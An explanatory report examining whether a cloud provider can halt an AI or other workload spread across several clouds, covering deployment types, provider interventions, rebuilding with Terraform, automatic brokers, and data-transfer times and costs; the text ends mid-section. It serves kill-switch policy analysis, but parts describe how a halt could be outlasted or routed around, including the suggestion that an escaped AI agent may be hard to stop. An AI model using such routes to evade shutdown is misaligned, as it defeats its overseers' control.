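# Multi-cloud and hybrid deployments, and whether one provider can halt a workload that runs on several

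## What are multi-cloud and hybrid deployments, and what can one provider switch off?

A multi-cloud deployment uses the computing services of two or more cloud companies. A hybrid deployment connects a cloud company's machines to machines the customer owns, either in the customer's own building or in rented space. Most large organisations have at least one of these. Some wanted lower prices or protection against outages, and others merged with a company that used a different provider.

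These arrangements matter to anyone who may need to stop a computer system quickly. In 2026 American policymakers proposed requiring "kill switches" for AI, or ways to shut a system down quickly during a harmful incident, and some of the proposals would let officials order their use. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in November 2026, describes such switches at many levels, from the software down to the chips and the buildings that house them. A cloud company controls several of these switches. But if the system also runs elsewhere, or its owner can restart it elsewhere, a halt by one cloud company may stop only part of it, or stop it only temporarily.

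### The parts of a deployment

A provider is a company that rents out computing on its own machines. The three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A workload is one or more running programs and the data they need.

Suppose a company sells translations made by its own AI model. It runs the model on rented machines at AWS and Google Cloud, and on a few servers at its head office. The workload consists of the program that answers requests, the model's weights (the large file of numbers that training produced) and a database of clients and their preferred terms.

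The company has an account with each provider. The provider attaches the bill, the staff's permissions and every machine the company rents to that account. Within AWS, the company chooses a region, a group of data centres in one part of the world, such as Ireland or northern Virginia. It gets its machines through the control plane, the management software that creates, changes and deletes machines and services. An engineer who wants ten more machines sends a request to the control plane, which finds them, starts them and adds them to the bill. AWS and Google each have their own control plane, and neither can operate the other's machines.

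The translation company packs its program into a container, which bundles it with all the files it needs to run. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, runs containers on a group of machines, restarts containers that fail and adds more when traffic rises. Its interface is much the same at every provider and on a customer's own servers, so the company can use nearly the same setup in all three places.

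Text files can also describe the underlying machines, networks and services that a workload needs, and a tool can create them from the description. Engineers call this infrastructure as code. One such tool is Terraform, made by the software company HashiCorp. In *Taming Infrastructure Workflow at Scale*, a talk for HashiCorp, Mishra used a single Terraform workflow to deploy to both AWS and Google's Kubernetes service. A customer with good files of this kind has most of the instructions for rebuilding its workload on another provider.

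If the company outgrows its server room, it may turn to colocation, which means renting space, power and network links in someone else's data centre and moving its own servers there. The data centre's operator controls physical access and electricity but has no login to the servers.

Finally, the company may keep a standby, a second copy of the workload in case it loses the first. A hot standby already serves requests. A warm one runs at small scale and needs more machines before it can take the full load. A cold one exists only as stored files until somebody starts it.

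### Four arrangements under one name

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which completed an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025, defines multi-cloud in its *Glossary* as a customer's use of two or more public clouds. This definition is too broad to be much help in predicting what happens when one provider cuts off service. That depends on how the customer has spread a particular workload.

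Often a multi-cloud customer runs each workload on only one provider. Suppose the translation company runs its translation service at AWS and its payroll at Azure, with no connection between them. The CMA calls this "siloed" multi-cloud. If AWS halts the company's account, translation stops completely and payroll carries on.

A workload can also be split into parts that run on different clouds and depend on each other. Suppose the client database sits at AWS while the model runs at Google and looks up each client's preferred terms at AWS before it translates. The CMA calls this "integrated" multi-cloud and gives a similar example, in which data is stored on one cloud and analysis runs on another. Unless the service can keep working without the missing part, either provider can stop all of it, so adding the second provider has increased the number of companies that can halt the service.

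A company may instead run everything at AWS and store a copy of the container, the weights, a recent database backup and the files that describe the infrastructure at Google. If AWS halts the workload, requests fail until someone starts the copy at Google, and the company loses whatever clients changed since the last backup. A warm standby shortens the interruption. According to an undated opinion piece in InformationWeek, some customers settle for a copy in another region of the same provider because of the cost and difficulty of using several clouds. That is sensible protection against a fire or a regional outage, but it doesn't protect against the provider itself, which can suspend an account in all its regions at once.

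The last possibility, as in the running example, is that the same workload is live in several places. A halt by one provider then removes some capacity, and the effect depends on how much spare capacity the others have. Suppose that AWS supplies 50% of the company's capacity, Google 30% and the server room 20%, and that the busiest hour of the day uses 70% of the total. If Google halts its share, 70% remains and clients notice nothing, provided that the company can redirect the traffic. If AWS halts its share, only 50% remains, and more than a quarter of requests at the busiest hour go unanswered or wait in a queue. The shortfall is the amount by which demand exceeds the remaining capacity, so the same halt at three in the morning might have no visible effect.

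The CMA uses the term "duplicated" multi-cloud for customers who mirror their systems so that some or all can run equivalently on two or more clouds. This covers both live copies and well-prepared standbys. The difference matters little to a competition regulator, since both let the customer leave a provider, but it matters to anyone trying to stop the workload. Shutting it down on one cloud interrupts service until a standby takes over, but may not interrupt it at all if a live copy is running on another.

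Real deployments mix all of these. A company may serve its model from AWS and Google Cloud and believe it has two live copies, when both depend on a single database at AWS. AWS can then stop the whole service, but Google cannot.

### What a provider can do to a customer, and what it cannot

On its own machines a provider has great technical power. Contracts and law limit when it may use that power, but the acts themselves are simple:

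- It can suspend the account. Staff lose the control plane, and the provider can shut down everything attached to the account.
- It can stop particular machines and leave the rest of the account alone. This halts the programs on them, though if the customer still has the control plane, Kubernetes or a similar tool may start replacements within minutes.
- It can revoke keys. Access keys are the credentials with which the customer's staff and programs call the provider's services; without them a program may go on computing but can no longer fetch files or order more machines. If the provider also holds the encryption keys, it can disable those and make stored data unreadable.
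- It can cut network access. Clients can't reach the model and the model can't reach anything outside. This blocks access, which is not the same as a halt: a training run that has all its data beside it could carry on behind the block.
- It can withhold data or delete it. Withholding is reversible. Deletion is final if the customer has no other copy.

Each of these interventions can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an intervention on infrastructure can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and one on the network can block a single address or cut the connections among many. Broader interventions disrupt more bystanders. They also point out that whoever has technical control of a switch need not be the AI system's developer or owner. AWS, for example, could stop the translation company's machines without understanding the model or having helped build it.

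AWS cannot stop the company's machines at Google because it has no credentials for Google's control plane and no physical access to Google's buildings. It also cannot stop machines in the company's own server room, leaving aside any equipment that a provider installed there and still manages. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an AI agent that has escaped its controlled environment without its operator's knowledge may require a combination of broader switches and more coordination among the people who control them.

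A provider also can't take back copies that have already left its systems. If the company's engineers have the program on their laptops and the weights on a disk at head office, AWS can delete every file in the account and the company still has what it needs to start again. But a business that only sends questions to someone else's model through AWS never receives the weights, although it may be able to reach the same model through another provider.

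### How common each arrangement is

Flexera's *2026 State of the Cloud Report* (2026) is the newest survey to ask about the types separately. Flexera sells software for managing technology and its costs, so it has a commercial interest in customers having complicated cloud setups. It surveyed 753 technical staff and executives worldwide from an independent panel in the winter of 2025.

Of these organisations, 73% were hybrid, 3 percentage points more than a year earlier. Another 14% used several public clouds and no private cloud (machines reserved for a single customer). Hybrid use was more common among organisations with more than 5,000 employees (78%) than among smaller ones (69%). In a shorter summary of the same survey, Flexera (2026) adds that 33% combined several public clouds with several private ones. These figures don't show whether a given workload could survive the loss of one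 provider, but the ranking of multi-cloud types is useful on that point. Applications isolated on different clouds ranked first, as before. Deliberate placement of workloads where they run best ranked last, along with "bursting", in which a workload that has filled one cloud spills over into another. Flexera thinks that many organisations ended up with complex clouds by chance.

The most recent percentages by type are from the 2024 edition, which had just over 750 respondents. BetaNews' *Managing spending is the biggest cloud challenge*, an article on that edition, reports that 57% of respondents had applications siloed on different clouds, up from 44% the year before, and 45% had data integration between clouds, up from 37%. Failover between clouds, meaning a switch to a second cloud when the first fails, was also one of the two most common types, so at least 45% had it. However, organisations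 could give more than one answer, and a single application with a failover plan would presumably be enough to count. The category also includes both cold files and live copies, so we can't tell from the survey how many workloads would keep running through a halt.

The same 2024 survey found that 89% of organisations were multi-cloud. In *Appendix I*, the CMA compared customer lists it obtained from AWS, Microsoft and Google, leaving out anyone who spent less than $1,000 a year with a provider. It found that only 7.5% of customers used at least two of the three in 2023, up from 6.8% in 2020.

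Much of the gap comes from who is counted. Flexera's respondents work mostly for sizeable organisations, while the CMA's lists include every small business with a modest bill. About 2% of customers spending less than $10,000 a year on cloud used more than one of the three, compared with 50–60% of those spending over $20 million. The CMA also suspects that some survey respondents count a public cloud plus a private one as multi-cloud. In *Appendix C*, it complains that the industry surveys submitted to it lacked technical details such as sampling methods and response rates. The CMA's own method misses customers listed under unrelated names and does not distinguish siloed use from integrated use.

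So most small customers have no second big provider, and a halt stops whatever they have in the cloud. The CMA found that customers with two clouds split their spending about 80/20 on average, and those with three about 75/20/5. A company that spends a fifth of its budget at its second provider is unlikely to have a full-size running copy of everything there. Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a given year, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025).

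InformationWeek's contributor says applications that span clouds are rare outside companies that sell software as an online service. The contributor adds that providers had no formal agreements to take over for one another when one failed, so a customer who wanted that had to build it.

### AI companies on several providers

Companies that build the most capable AI models have some of the strongest reasons to use several clouds, chiefly because no single provider has had enough chips for them. OpenAI once ran everything on Microsoft's Azure, as its contract required. According to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*, OpenAI had to stagger the launch of its GPT-4.5 model in February 2025 because it had run out of chips, and a new contract later that year allowed it to buy elsewhere. By March 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed Microsoft, Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and Google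 Cloud as its cloud partners.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in October 2025 that it spreads its computing over Google's TPU chips, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors (*Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*). In April 2026 it confirmed that it trains and runs Claude on all three, and gave resilience as one of the benefits (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon remained its primary cloud provider. The trade publication Converge Digest also lists Fluidstack, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI among Anthropic's suppliers.

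You can't tell from a list of suppliers which of the four arrangements a company has. OpenAI could be training one model at Oracle and serving another from Azure, in which case each provider could halt a different workload. Anthropic looks closer to live copies, since customers can get Claude through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. But a model sold through one provider's catalogue may be running on another company's machines, and Anthropic has not published how much of Claude's traffic each provider carries. If its computing is split as unevenly as the spending of the large customers the CMA studied, a halt by Amazon would remove far more capacity than a halt by any of the others.

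## How is a workload rebuilt on another provider?

Suppose the translation company ran its service only at AWS, and AWS has suspended the company's account. The engineers want to restart the service at Google Cloud, where the company already has an account. AWS has no control over the company's dealings with Google, but it can withhold whatever the company left in the AWS account, which can delay the rebuild at almost every step.

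### The steps in order

The engineers start with the company's Terraform files, which describe the machines and other objects the company wants. Terraform uses the files to work out which objects depend on others. The files are usually kept in a Git repository, which stores every version of them, and each engineer who works on them has a full copy. The company therefore rarely loses the files in a suspension, unless the only current copy was on an AWS server.

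A more likely problem is that the files are out of date. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that only 89% of the reference solutions in IaC-Eval, a set of Terraform test tasks from 2024, got through initialisation, in which Terraform downloads the plugins it needs. Only 59% got through planning. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, updated the same tasks for newer versions of Terraform and its AWS plugin, and also had to correct plain mistakes. These were exercises, and a company that deploys from its files every day would notice if they broke. It may not notice if the files for a standby it never starts stop working.

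Terraform records what it has already created in a state file, which links each name in the description, such as "client database", to the identifier of a real object at the provider. When an engineer runs the `plan` command, Terraform checks the current condition of each recorded object, compares it with the description and lists what it would create, change or delete. Nothing changes until the engineer runs `apply`, which carries out the list and updates the state file. OpenTofu, an open-source version that other developers split off in 2023 after HashiCorp restricted Terraform's licence, works the same way.

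A lockout can disrupt the comparison in two ways. AWS customers often keep the state file in AWS's own storage service, and without it Terraform has no record of what it built. Even if the engineers have a copy, Terraform's queries about the old machines return errors, so planning fails if the AWS and Google objects share one state file. Engineers can get around this by starting with an empty state file that covers only Google. Terraform then treats every object as missing and plans to create them all.

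Restoring an existing system from a backup is messier. Meisner and Little, in *Using Terraform to Manage Multiple Kubernetes Clusters On-Premises and in the Cloud*, describe a client whose management cluster had to be recoverable on new machines. After a restore, neither state file was right, because the new one described a fresh installation that the restore had overwritten and the old one pointed to machines that no longer existed. They put the old file back, removed its entry for the cluster and imported the new cluster in its place. This procedure had to be worked out before an emergency, and they later turned it into a script.

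With a plan and a Google login, `apply` creates the network, then the machines that need it, and records their identifiers in the new state file. AWS can stop this only if the engineers sign in to Google through a service hosted at AWS or run Terraform from a server there. The step can still fail if Google doesn't have enough chips free, and it can fail halfway. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* that Terraform has no built-in way to undo a failed deployment, so someone may have to clean up half-made resources by hand.

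The engineers next set up a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines under one Kubernetes installation. Google offers Kubernetes as a managed service, so this takes only a short piece of Terraform. They then load the company's Kubernetes files, which might specify four copies of the translation program with one graphics processor each. None of this needs AWS, but the files may still contain AWS names, such as a disk type. In that case, the program waits for a disk that is never created.

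To start the program, each machine downloads the container image (the packaged program) from a registry. If the company kept its images only in AWS's registry, the download fails and Kubernetes keeps retrying. The engineers can rebuild the image from source code if they still have the code and the public packages it uses. They also have to rebuild it if they built it only for Arm processors, such as AWS's Graviton, and the new machines have Intel processors.

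Next, the engineers load the model's weights and the latest database backup, and give the program its secrets, which are the passwords, keys and certificates it uses to reach other systems. The service can then translate again, using its clients' preferred terms as of the last backup. A lockout does the most damage at this step. If the only backup was in the AWS account, the rebuilt service starts with no client data. A backup stored at Google doesn't help either if the key that decrypts it is in AWS's key service. Secrets are easier to replace than data. The engineers can set a new database password themselves, but they need a business partner's cooperation to get a new key to that partner's system.

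The service now runs at a new address that clients don't know. The company changes its entry in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as a website's into numerical addresses, so that its name points to the new address at Google. If the company managed its DNS entries at AWS, it first has to switch to another DNS service through the firm that registered its domain, which is harder if that firm was also AWS.

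Last, the engineers check the rebuilt workload by sending it test sentences, comparing the output with known translations and watching for errors under real traffic. The old measurements and alarms are probably in the AWS account too, so the engineers may have no baseline for normal behaviour.

### One language, different objects

HashiCorp's *Plan for failover* recommends using Terraform to reuse a configuration across several regions and cloud providers. A team can keep the same language, commands and habits when it moves to another provider, but it can reuse much less of the configuration files. For example, the guide lists a load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines, as `aws_lb` at AWS, `azurerm_lb` at Azure and `google_compute_forwarding_rule` at Google, and Terraform does not translate between them.

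The table shows the main lines that describe one small Kubernetes cluster at each provider. Both versions specify three machines, each with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | `aws_eks_cluster` | `google_container_cluster` |
| Name | `name = "translate"` | `name = "translate"` |
| Location | `subnet_ids = [aws_subnet.a.id, aws_subnet.b.id]` | `location = "europe-west4-a"` |
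| Permissions | `role_arn = aws_iam_role.cluster.arn` | optional; Google has a default |
| Where the machines are described | a separate `aws_eks_node_group` | the same block as the cluster |
| Number of machines | `desired_size = 3` | `initial_node_count = 3` |
| Type of machine | `instance_types = ["m5.xlarge"]` | `machine_type = "e2-standard-4"` |

The AWS and Google versions have only the name in common. The AWS version also refers to two subnets (sections of a network) and a set of permissions, which the engineers must describe elsewhere in the files, while the Google version can use a default network and account. A find-and-replace wouldn't turn one into the other, because the two providers divide the job differently.

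Teams deal with this by writing a module, a reusable piece of Terraform, for each provider. The modules take the same inputs, such as a name and a number of machines, so the rest of the company can ignore the difference, but someone has to write and maintain each one. *Aristotle Cloud Federation* (2021) describes how a team running scientific programs used Terraform to automate Kubernetes clusters on AWS and Google. The configuration differed by provider, although public examples helped. The team could also create a cluster on Azure, but found the AWS and Google options easier to implement and more clearly documented.

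### What carries over and what does not

Containers move most easily. A container image that runs on an Intel machine at AWS will normally run on an Intel machine at Google or in the company's server room. Kubernetes files mostly carry over too, except the parts that request something from the provider, such as a disk or a public address. Open-source databases such as PostgreSQL are available nearly everywhere, and engineers can export the data from one provider and load it at another.

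File storage is nearly as portable. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SkyPilot*, note that Azure and Google both offer storage interfaces similar to S3, AWS's storage service. Their own software uses all three, and the adapter for each provider's storage took only 400–500 lines of code.

Rebuilding a workload is difficult when it depends on services that only one provider sells. *Cloud Revolution* (2025) gives the example of AWS Lambda, which runs short pieces of code on demand without the customer renting a machine. Moving such an application to Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Functions, takes substantial rewriting. A provider's own databases raise the same problem because the program's queries are written for an interface that no other provider offers. Message queues, which hold tasks until a program is ready for them, seem similar across providers but can differ in whether they preserve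 order or deliver a message twice. A program that relied on one behaviour may go wrong under the other without any error message.

Access rules hardly carry over. AWS and Google use different names for permissions and attach them to different things, so an engineer has to decide again who may read the client database. Networks are also laid out differently, since an AWS network belongs to one region while a Google network can span the world. The service fails if the rules are too strict, and the database may be open to strangers if they are too loose.

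*Reverse Migration of Cloud Applications to On-premises* (Jindal, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tursio, a company that sells AI software to regulated businesses, rebuilt its AWS application layer by layer to run on customers' own machines. The team replaced the AWS service that ran the program with containers, S3 with a small piece of code that stores files on a local disk, AWS's workflow service with ordinary scheduled jobs, and AWS's logging service with plain log files. The database was already PostgreSQL, so the team installed it locally.

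Two services, login and the AI models, were too complex or costly to reproduce. Users still log in through Microsoft's identity service, and by default the program sends its AI requests to OpenAI models in the customer's Azure account, though customers can use their own models instead. So a copy moved from AWS to the customer's own building may still stop working if Microsoft suspends the customer. Tursio keeps the two versions synchronized by releasing updates every three weeks, with one of those weeks spent on testing. This is the company's own account of its product and contains few measurements, but the list of services it did not reproduce is informative because Tursio had an incentive to keep that list short.

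### Software that rebuilds without being asked

Engineers can automate part of this work with an approach called GitOps. A program inside the Kubernetes cluster, such as Argo CD or Flux, fetches the company's Kubernetes files from the repository every few minutes, compares them with what is running and corrects any difference.

If someone at AWS deleted the translation program but left the cluster and its access to the repository alone, GitOps could restore the program within minutes. It can't undo the suspension of the whole account, because the correcting program was running on the machines that AWS has stopped. GitOps still saves time at Google, where the engineers can install the correcting program on the new cluster, give it the repository's address and let it load the rest, though it doesn't bring back the data.

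Other software manages several clusters together. Karmada, an open-source example, can distribute a program over clusters at AWS and Google and start replacement copies at Google if the AWS cluster stops responding. But if Karmada itself was running in the suspended account, the customer loses it too and can't use it to start those copies.

A broker also chooses the provider. *The Sky Above The Clouds* (2022) describes an "intercloud broker" that takes a user's job and its description, selects the clouds, and manages the work on them. Yang and colleagues built SkyPilot at the University of California, Berkeley. It is a working broker for batch jobs, which run to completion, such as training a model. It supports AWS, Azure and Google.

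A SkyPilot user specifies what each task needs, for example either an Nvidia V100 graphics processor or a Google TPU, and where its data is. SkyPilot lists every machine type and location that meets those needs. It then picks either the combination that finishes soonest or the one with the lowest total cost, counting the rent for each task and the fees for moving data between tasks. In one test, 150 GB of training images were stored at AWS. Moving them to Google cost $13 and training the model there cost $44, while training at AWS would have cost $85. With four times as much data, the transfer fee would have outweighed the savings. In another test, SkyPilot spread three linked tasks over all three providers, which cut the cost from $165 to about $33 and the time from 15.4 hours to 5.8, compared with using Azure alone.

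If a location lacks free machines, or the customer has reached its quota there, SkyPilot rules that location out for a while, recalculates and tries the next one, which may be at another provider. Such refusals are common with scarce chips. At AWS, Yang and colleagues needed three to five attempts to get eight V100s. They also ran 40 gene-sequencing jobs on Google's spot machines, which are cheap because the provider may take them back at any time. SkyPilot moved 22 interrupted jobs to another Google region, and all 40 were done after about 16 hours. In a comparison group that stayed in the original region, the last job took 32 hours.

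A broker might treat a refusal caused by a suspended account as one more failed attempt and move the job to another provider, without anyone deciding to evade the halt. This is a guess, because Yang and colleagues tested shortages, not suspensions. The broker would still need a copy of the data outside the locked account. In the trials, users had their own accounts with each provider, but Yang and colleagues expect commercial brokers to rent the machines themselves and bill the users. A provider might then know only the broker and have trouble telling whose job it was running.

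Researchers have since built other tools around SkyPilot. Its *Concept* page lists several, including Skyplane, which copies data between clouds, and SkyServe, which keeps a model answering requests. In *SkyServe*, Mao, Xia and colleagues (2024) designed the tool to run mainly on spot machines, which providers frequently take back. The user's settings file lists acceptable places, for example one AWS region and all of Google's. SkyServe keeps a few more copies of the model than it needs and regularly tests whether each can answer. When a copy disappears, SkyServe looks for a new spot machine, preferring places where the provider hasn't recently taken one back, and rents a normal-price machine to fill the gap.

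Mao and colleagues tested this with real interruptions, using a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 model. With SkyServe, between 0.34% and 0.62% of requests failed. When spot machines were scarce, AWS's own scaling service, limited to one region, failed on 36% of requests. SkyServe also cost 41–44% less than using only normal-price machines. The test shows that a service can survive the loss of individual machines, and even a region with no spot machines left. However, all three regions in the live test belonged to AWS, so suspending the AWS account would have stopped every copy of the service.

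For SkyServe, a provider deliberately stopping one machine is much like a provider reclaiming a spot machine. To halt a workload under such a system, someone would have to stop the controller, which orders the replacements, or block replacements in every location on the list.

### Can language models write the missing files?

A customer with no description for a second provider used to need an engineer who knew that provider well to write one. Language models can now draft it. Most research, however, tests whether models can write new files for AWS from a plain-English request, rather than translate existing files from one cloud to another. *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models in CI/CD Configuration* (2025) covers translation, but between two services that build and test software automatically. The translations improved considerably when the models had written guidelines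 and could repeatedly correct their work.

The models' success rate depends on how strict the test is and how many attempts they get. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote Terraform that passed every check on the first attempt for 62.4% of Jouini's 186 AWS tasks. The older GPT-4o managed 41.4% alone, 70.4% when it could look up documentation, and 84.4% when it could also see the error messages and retry up to three times. That last setup took about a minute and a half per task. The checks covered the form of the files, the Terraform plan and whether the plan met the request, but Jouini did not create the machines.

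Zhang and colleagues gave six models 153 tasks in CloudFormation, AWS's own description language, and deployed the results. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 succeeded at the first attempt in 30.2% and 26.8% of cases. With up to 25 attempts, error messages and some human feedback, all six models passed 90%. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) found that when models repair faulty files, the benefit of such feedback levels off after about five rounds, in line with earlier work on writing the files. A file that deploys may still not do what the user wanted. By the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, only 25.2% of the results matched the request.

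Changing an existing system seems harder than writing a small new one. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks that each require an addition to existing AWS infrastructure code, averaging about ten files. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of the tasks in a single attempt. By contrast, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent using Terraform to set up virtual machines on Azure needed two steps on average, one to write the file and one to deploy it.

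Some errors take an engineer only seconds to fix. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested seven models and found that 346 of 413 planning failures occurred because the model had declared a variable, such as a name or a password, without giving it a value. Small models also invent settings, and Jouini found that they often can't correct the mistake because the error message rejects the wrong setting without naming the right one. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) describes mismatched references between objects and hidden rules about the order in which objects must be created, some of which show up only at deployment. Fixing one error can cause another. In *TerraProbe* (2026), a Gemini model's repairs removed the targeted fault 83.3% of the time, but only 39.6% of the repaired files passed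 planning.

Security is the weakest point. Vargas and colleagues gave the models detailed security instructions and ran two automatic scanners on the files. Claude Opus 4 did best, but only 23.1% of its files passed the stricter scanner, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5.4. A bank would be unable to use such a draft without review, but the security failures matter less to someone who only wants a program running again and doesn't mind the risk.

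Better models have since replaced the ones in these tests, so current success rates are probably higher. Translation also has an advantage over writing from a request, because the old files record in detail what the customer had. A model that can run `plan` and `apply` in a real Google account also gets the error messages that helped so much in the experiments.

Language models probably make it easier to leave a provider, mainly for customers who never prepared a second description and whose programs already run in containers with an open database. For these customers, drafting the files was a large part of the work. Models help less with a program built around one provider's own queues and databases, because the model has to change the program as well and someone has to test that it still works correctly. They add little for a company that already maintains modules for both clouds. They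 also can't restore a client database whose only backup is in the suspended account.

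## How quickly can a workload move, and what slows it?

A small program with good backups can be running at another provider about ten minutes after someone starts the recovery. A large AI model may be running again in seconds or offline for months, depending mostly on whether its owner already has suitable chips at a second provider. Transferring data matters less, because even the weights of a very large model can cross a fast link in minutes.

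### The parts of recovery time

When AWS suspends the translation company's account, several steps delay the move to Google. The company has to notice the suspension and decide to move rather than wait for AWS to lift it. It then needs machines and its data at Google. The program has to start and pass its tests, and clients' requests have to reach the new address.

Engineers can get the machines and copy the data at the same time. The other steps mostly happen in order, so:

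recovery time = noticing + deciding + the longer of (getting machines, moving data) + starting + redirecting

Suppose noticing takes 5 minutes, deciding 60, getting machines 10, moving data 15, starting 10 and redirecting 5. If the data moves while the machines are being obtained, the total is 95 minutes. A link that moved the data in 2 minutes would save only 5 minutes, because getting the machines would still take 10. Software that made the decision automatically would save an hour.

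A company may have good reasons to take its time deciding whether to move. Moving is expensive, the backup may lack the latest changes, and AWS might restore the account within hours. The company may also lack people who can do the work. InformationWeek's contributor describes expertise in running software across clouds as thin. Redirecting traffic can also be slow, because computers store DNS answers for a period that the company sets in advance. If that period is an hour, some clients will keep calling the dead address for up to an hour.

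A cold standby avoids the wait to transfer files between clouds, if the files are already stored at Google. A warm standby also avoids much of the wait to get machines and start the program. With a hot standby, the only remaining steps are noticing that the AWS copy has stopped and redirecting requests. A load balancer outside AWS can do both in seconds by sending requests to whichever copy responds.

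The most useful measurements of a small move come from Gokhale's master's thesis, *Designing a Robust Multi-Cloud DevOps Strategy for Kubernetes Disaster Recovery* (2023). A script created a two-machine Kubernetes cluster, installed a backup tool and restored a blog with its database. Over 20 runs in each direction, the move averaged 525 seconds from Google to Azure and 599 seconds from Azure to Google. Restoring the blog on a cluster already running took just over a minute at Google and just under two at Azure, so a warm standby would have removed most of the wait.

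Gokhale measured the time from starting the script until the blog was ready, which excludes the time needed to notice a problem, decide to move and redirect traffic. It also excludes copying the backups, which the system had already sent to the other provider. The system made a backup every five minutes and copied the latest one across every five minutes, so a sudden failure would have lost at most ten minutes of changes.

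Tong (2023), in *Cloud Native Application Disaster Recovery in a Multi-Cloud Environment*, compared two ways to rebuild an AWS application on Azure: running a Terraform script and creating each component by hand on Azure's website. Terraform took about 75% less time, and it saved more as the number of components grew. Tong's design keeps only a copy of the database at the second provider, so the customer doesn't have to transfer the data during a move or pay for idle machines.

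### How long the data takes to copy

Transfer time is the size of the data in bits divided by the speed of the line. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table also shows a dataset of 10 petabytes (PB), 10,000 times larger.

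| Line | Speed | 1 TB of weights | 10 PB of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow private link | 0.5 Gbps | 4.4 hours | 5 years |
| One encrypted tunnel (VPN) over the internet | 1.25 Gbps | 1.8 hours | 2 years |
| One Google machine over the public internet | 7 Gbps | 19 minutes | 132 days |
| Dedicated link | 10 Gbps | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| Fast dedicated link | 100 Gbps | 80 seconds | 9 days |

Real lines come fairly close to these speeds. *Understanding Cross-Cloud Interconnects* (Eliav, Keslassy and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several kinds of connection between AWS and Google Cloud. A dedicated 10 Gbps link delivered its full rate minus about 5% overhead, except between continents, where the longer delay reduced the speed. A single VPN tunnel reached its 1.25 Gbps limit only in long transfers. Shorter transfers into AWS were often much slower, because AWS's equipment needed at least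 five minutes of heavy incoming traffic before it scaled up.

The 7 Gbps limit is Google's cap on what one machine may send to a public internet address. When Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2023) published *Skyplane*, the paper on the copying tool of that name, AWS capped this traffic at 5 Gbps or half the machine's total bandwidth, whichever was larger. A customer can get around these caps by using more machines. In one test, Jain and colleagues sent 16 GB from an Azure region in the eastern United States to AWS in Tokyo. This took 73 seconds with one machine at each end, and 16 seconds with four machines per region and some of the data relayed through other regions. Relaying roughly doubled the speed between continents but made almost no difference within a continent.

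Storage can be slower than the network. At the time of the Skyplane tests, for example, Azure limited reads of a single piece of a stored file to 60 megabytes per second. At that rate, reading 1 TB stored as one piece would take more than four and a half hours, however fast the network was. Engineers avoid this by splitting the weights into many pieces and reading them in parallel.

### New direct links between clouds

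Until recently, a private line between two clouds had to be planned in advance. With Google's older service, Cross-Cloud Interconnect, the customer rents a physical port from each provider in the same building and sets up the route between them. Eliav and colleagues allow 72 hours for this, based on their own experience, while Okuri (2026), in *AWS Interconnect*, gives one to four weeks.

In November 2025, AWS previewed a link to Google Cloud over physical connections the two companies had already installed. A customer creates the link at one provider and approves it at the other, and Okuri had one working within minutes. AWS (2026) made the service generally available in April, with Google as its first partner and speeds from 1 to 100 Gbps, though only between a few pairs of neighbouring regions. A month later, AWS (2026) added a 500 Mbps link that is free on the AWS side and listed a connection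 to Oracle's cloud as a public preview. Microsoft is joining as well, and Microsoft Azure's *Introducing Azure Multicloud Interconnect for AWS* promises up to 100 Gbps at general availability.

These links are more useful for preparing a move than for carrying one out during a halt. One end belongs to the customer's AWS account, so suspending the account would presumably cut the link. Before that happens, the customer can use the link to keep a second copy of its data up to date. Even the free link can carry about 160 TB a month, enough for a database that changes by 5 TB a day.

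### What the copy costs

Providers generally charge for data that leaves but not for data that arrives. The fee per gigabyte is the same whether the copy is fast or slow. Sending 1 TB from North America or Europe costs about $78 at the list prices in Microsoft Azure's *Bandwidth pricing*. Sending 1 TB to a destination in North America or Europe costs about $112 on the default network tier in Google Cloud's *All networking pricing*. Jain and colleagues put AWS's 2023 price at $0.09 per gigabyte, or about $90 per terabyte. Anyone who can afford to run a trillion-parameter model can easily pay these fees.

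Sending the 10 PB dataset from Google to North America would cost about $745,000 at list price. Microsoft Azure publishes prices only for transfers of up to 500 TB a month, which would cost about $29,000, and asks larger customers to negotiate.

Direct links cost less for large transfers because neither provider charges by the gigabyte. For a 10 Gbps link within northern Virginia, AWS charges $12.33 an hour, and Okuri lists Google's share as $19. A customer could move 1 TB for one hour's rent, about $31. Sending 10 PB over a 100 Gbps link would take about nine days, and Google's share would be about $33,000. If AWS charges ten times its 10 Gbps price, its share would be another $27,000. The estimated total of roughly $60,000 is less than a tenth of Google's charge for sending the same data over the internet.

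Some customers can avoid the fees. Microsoft Azure waives them for customers who are leaving, and AWS offers eligible customers free transfer when they move all their data out, according to *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. AWS also offers reduced rates for some uses under the European Union's Data Act. But a locked-out customer can't use these offers if it can't read its data. A customer that already has a full backup at Google and restores it in the same region has little or nothing to transfer.

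### Why chips can take longer than data

Ordinary processors are usually available within minutes. Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models, are much harder to get.

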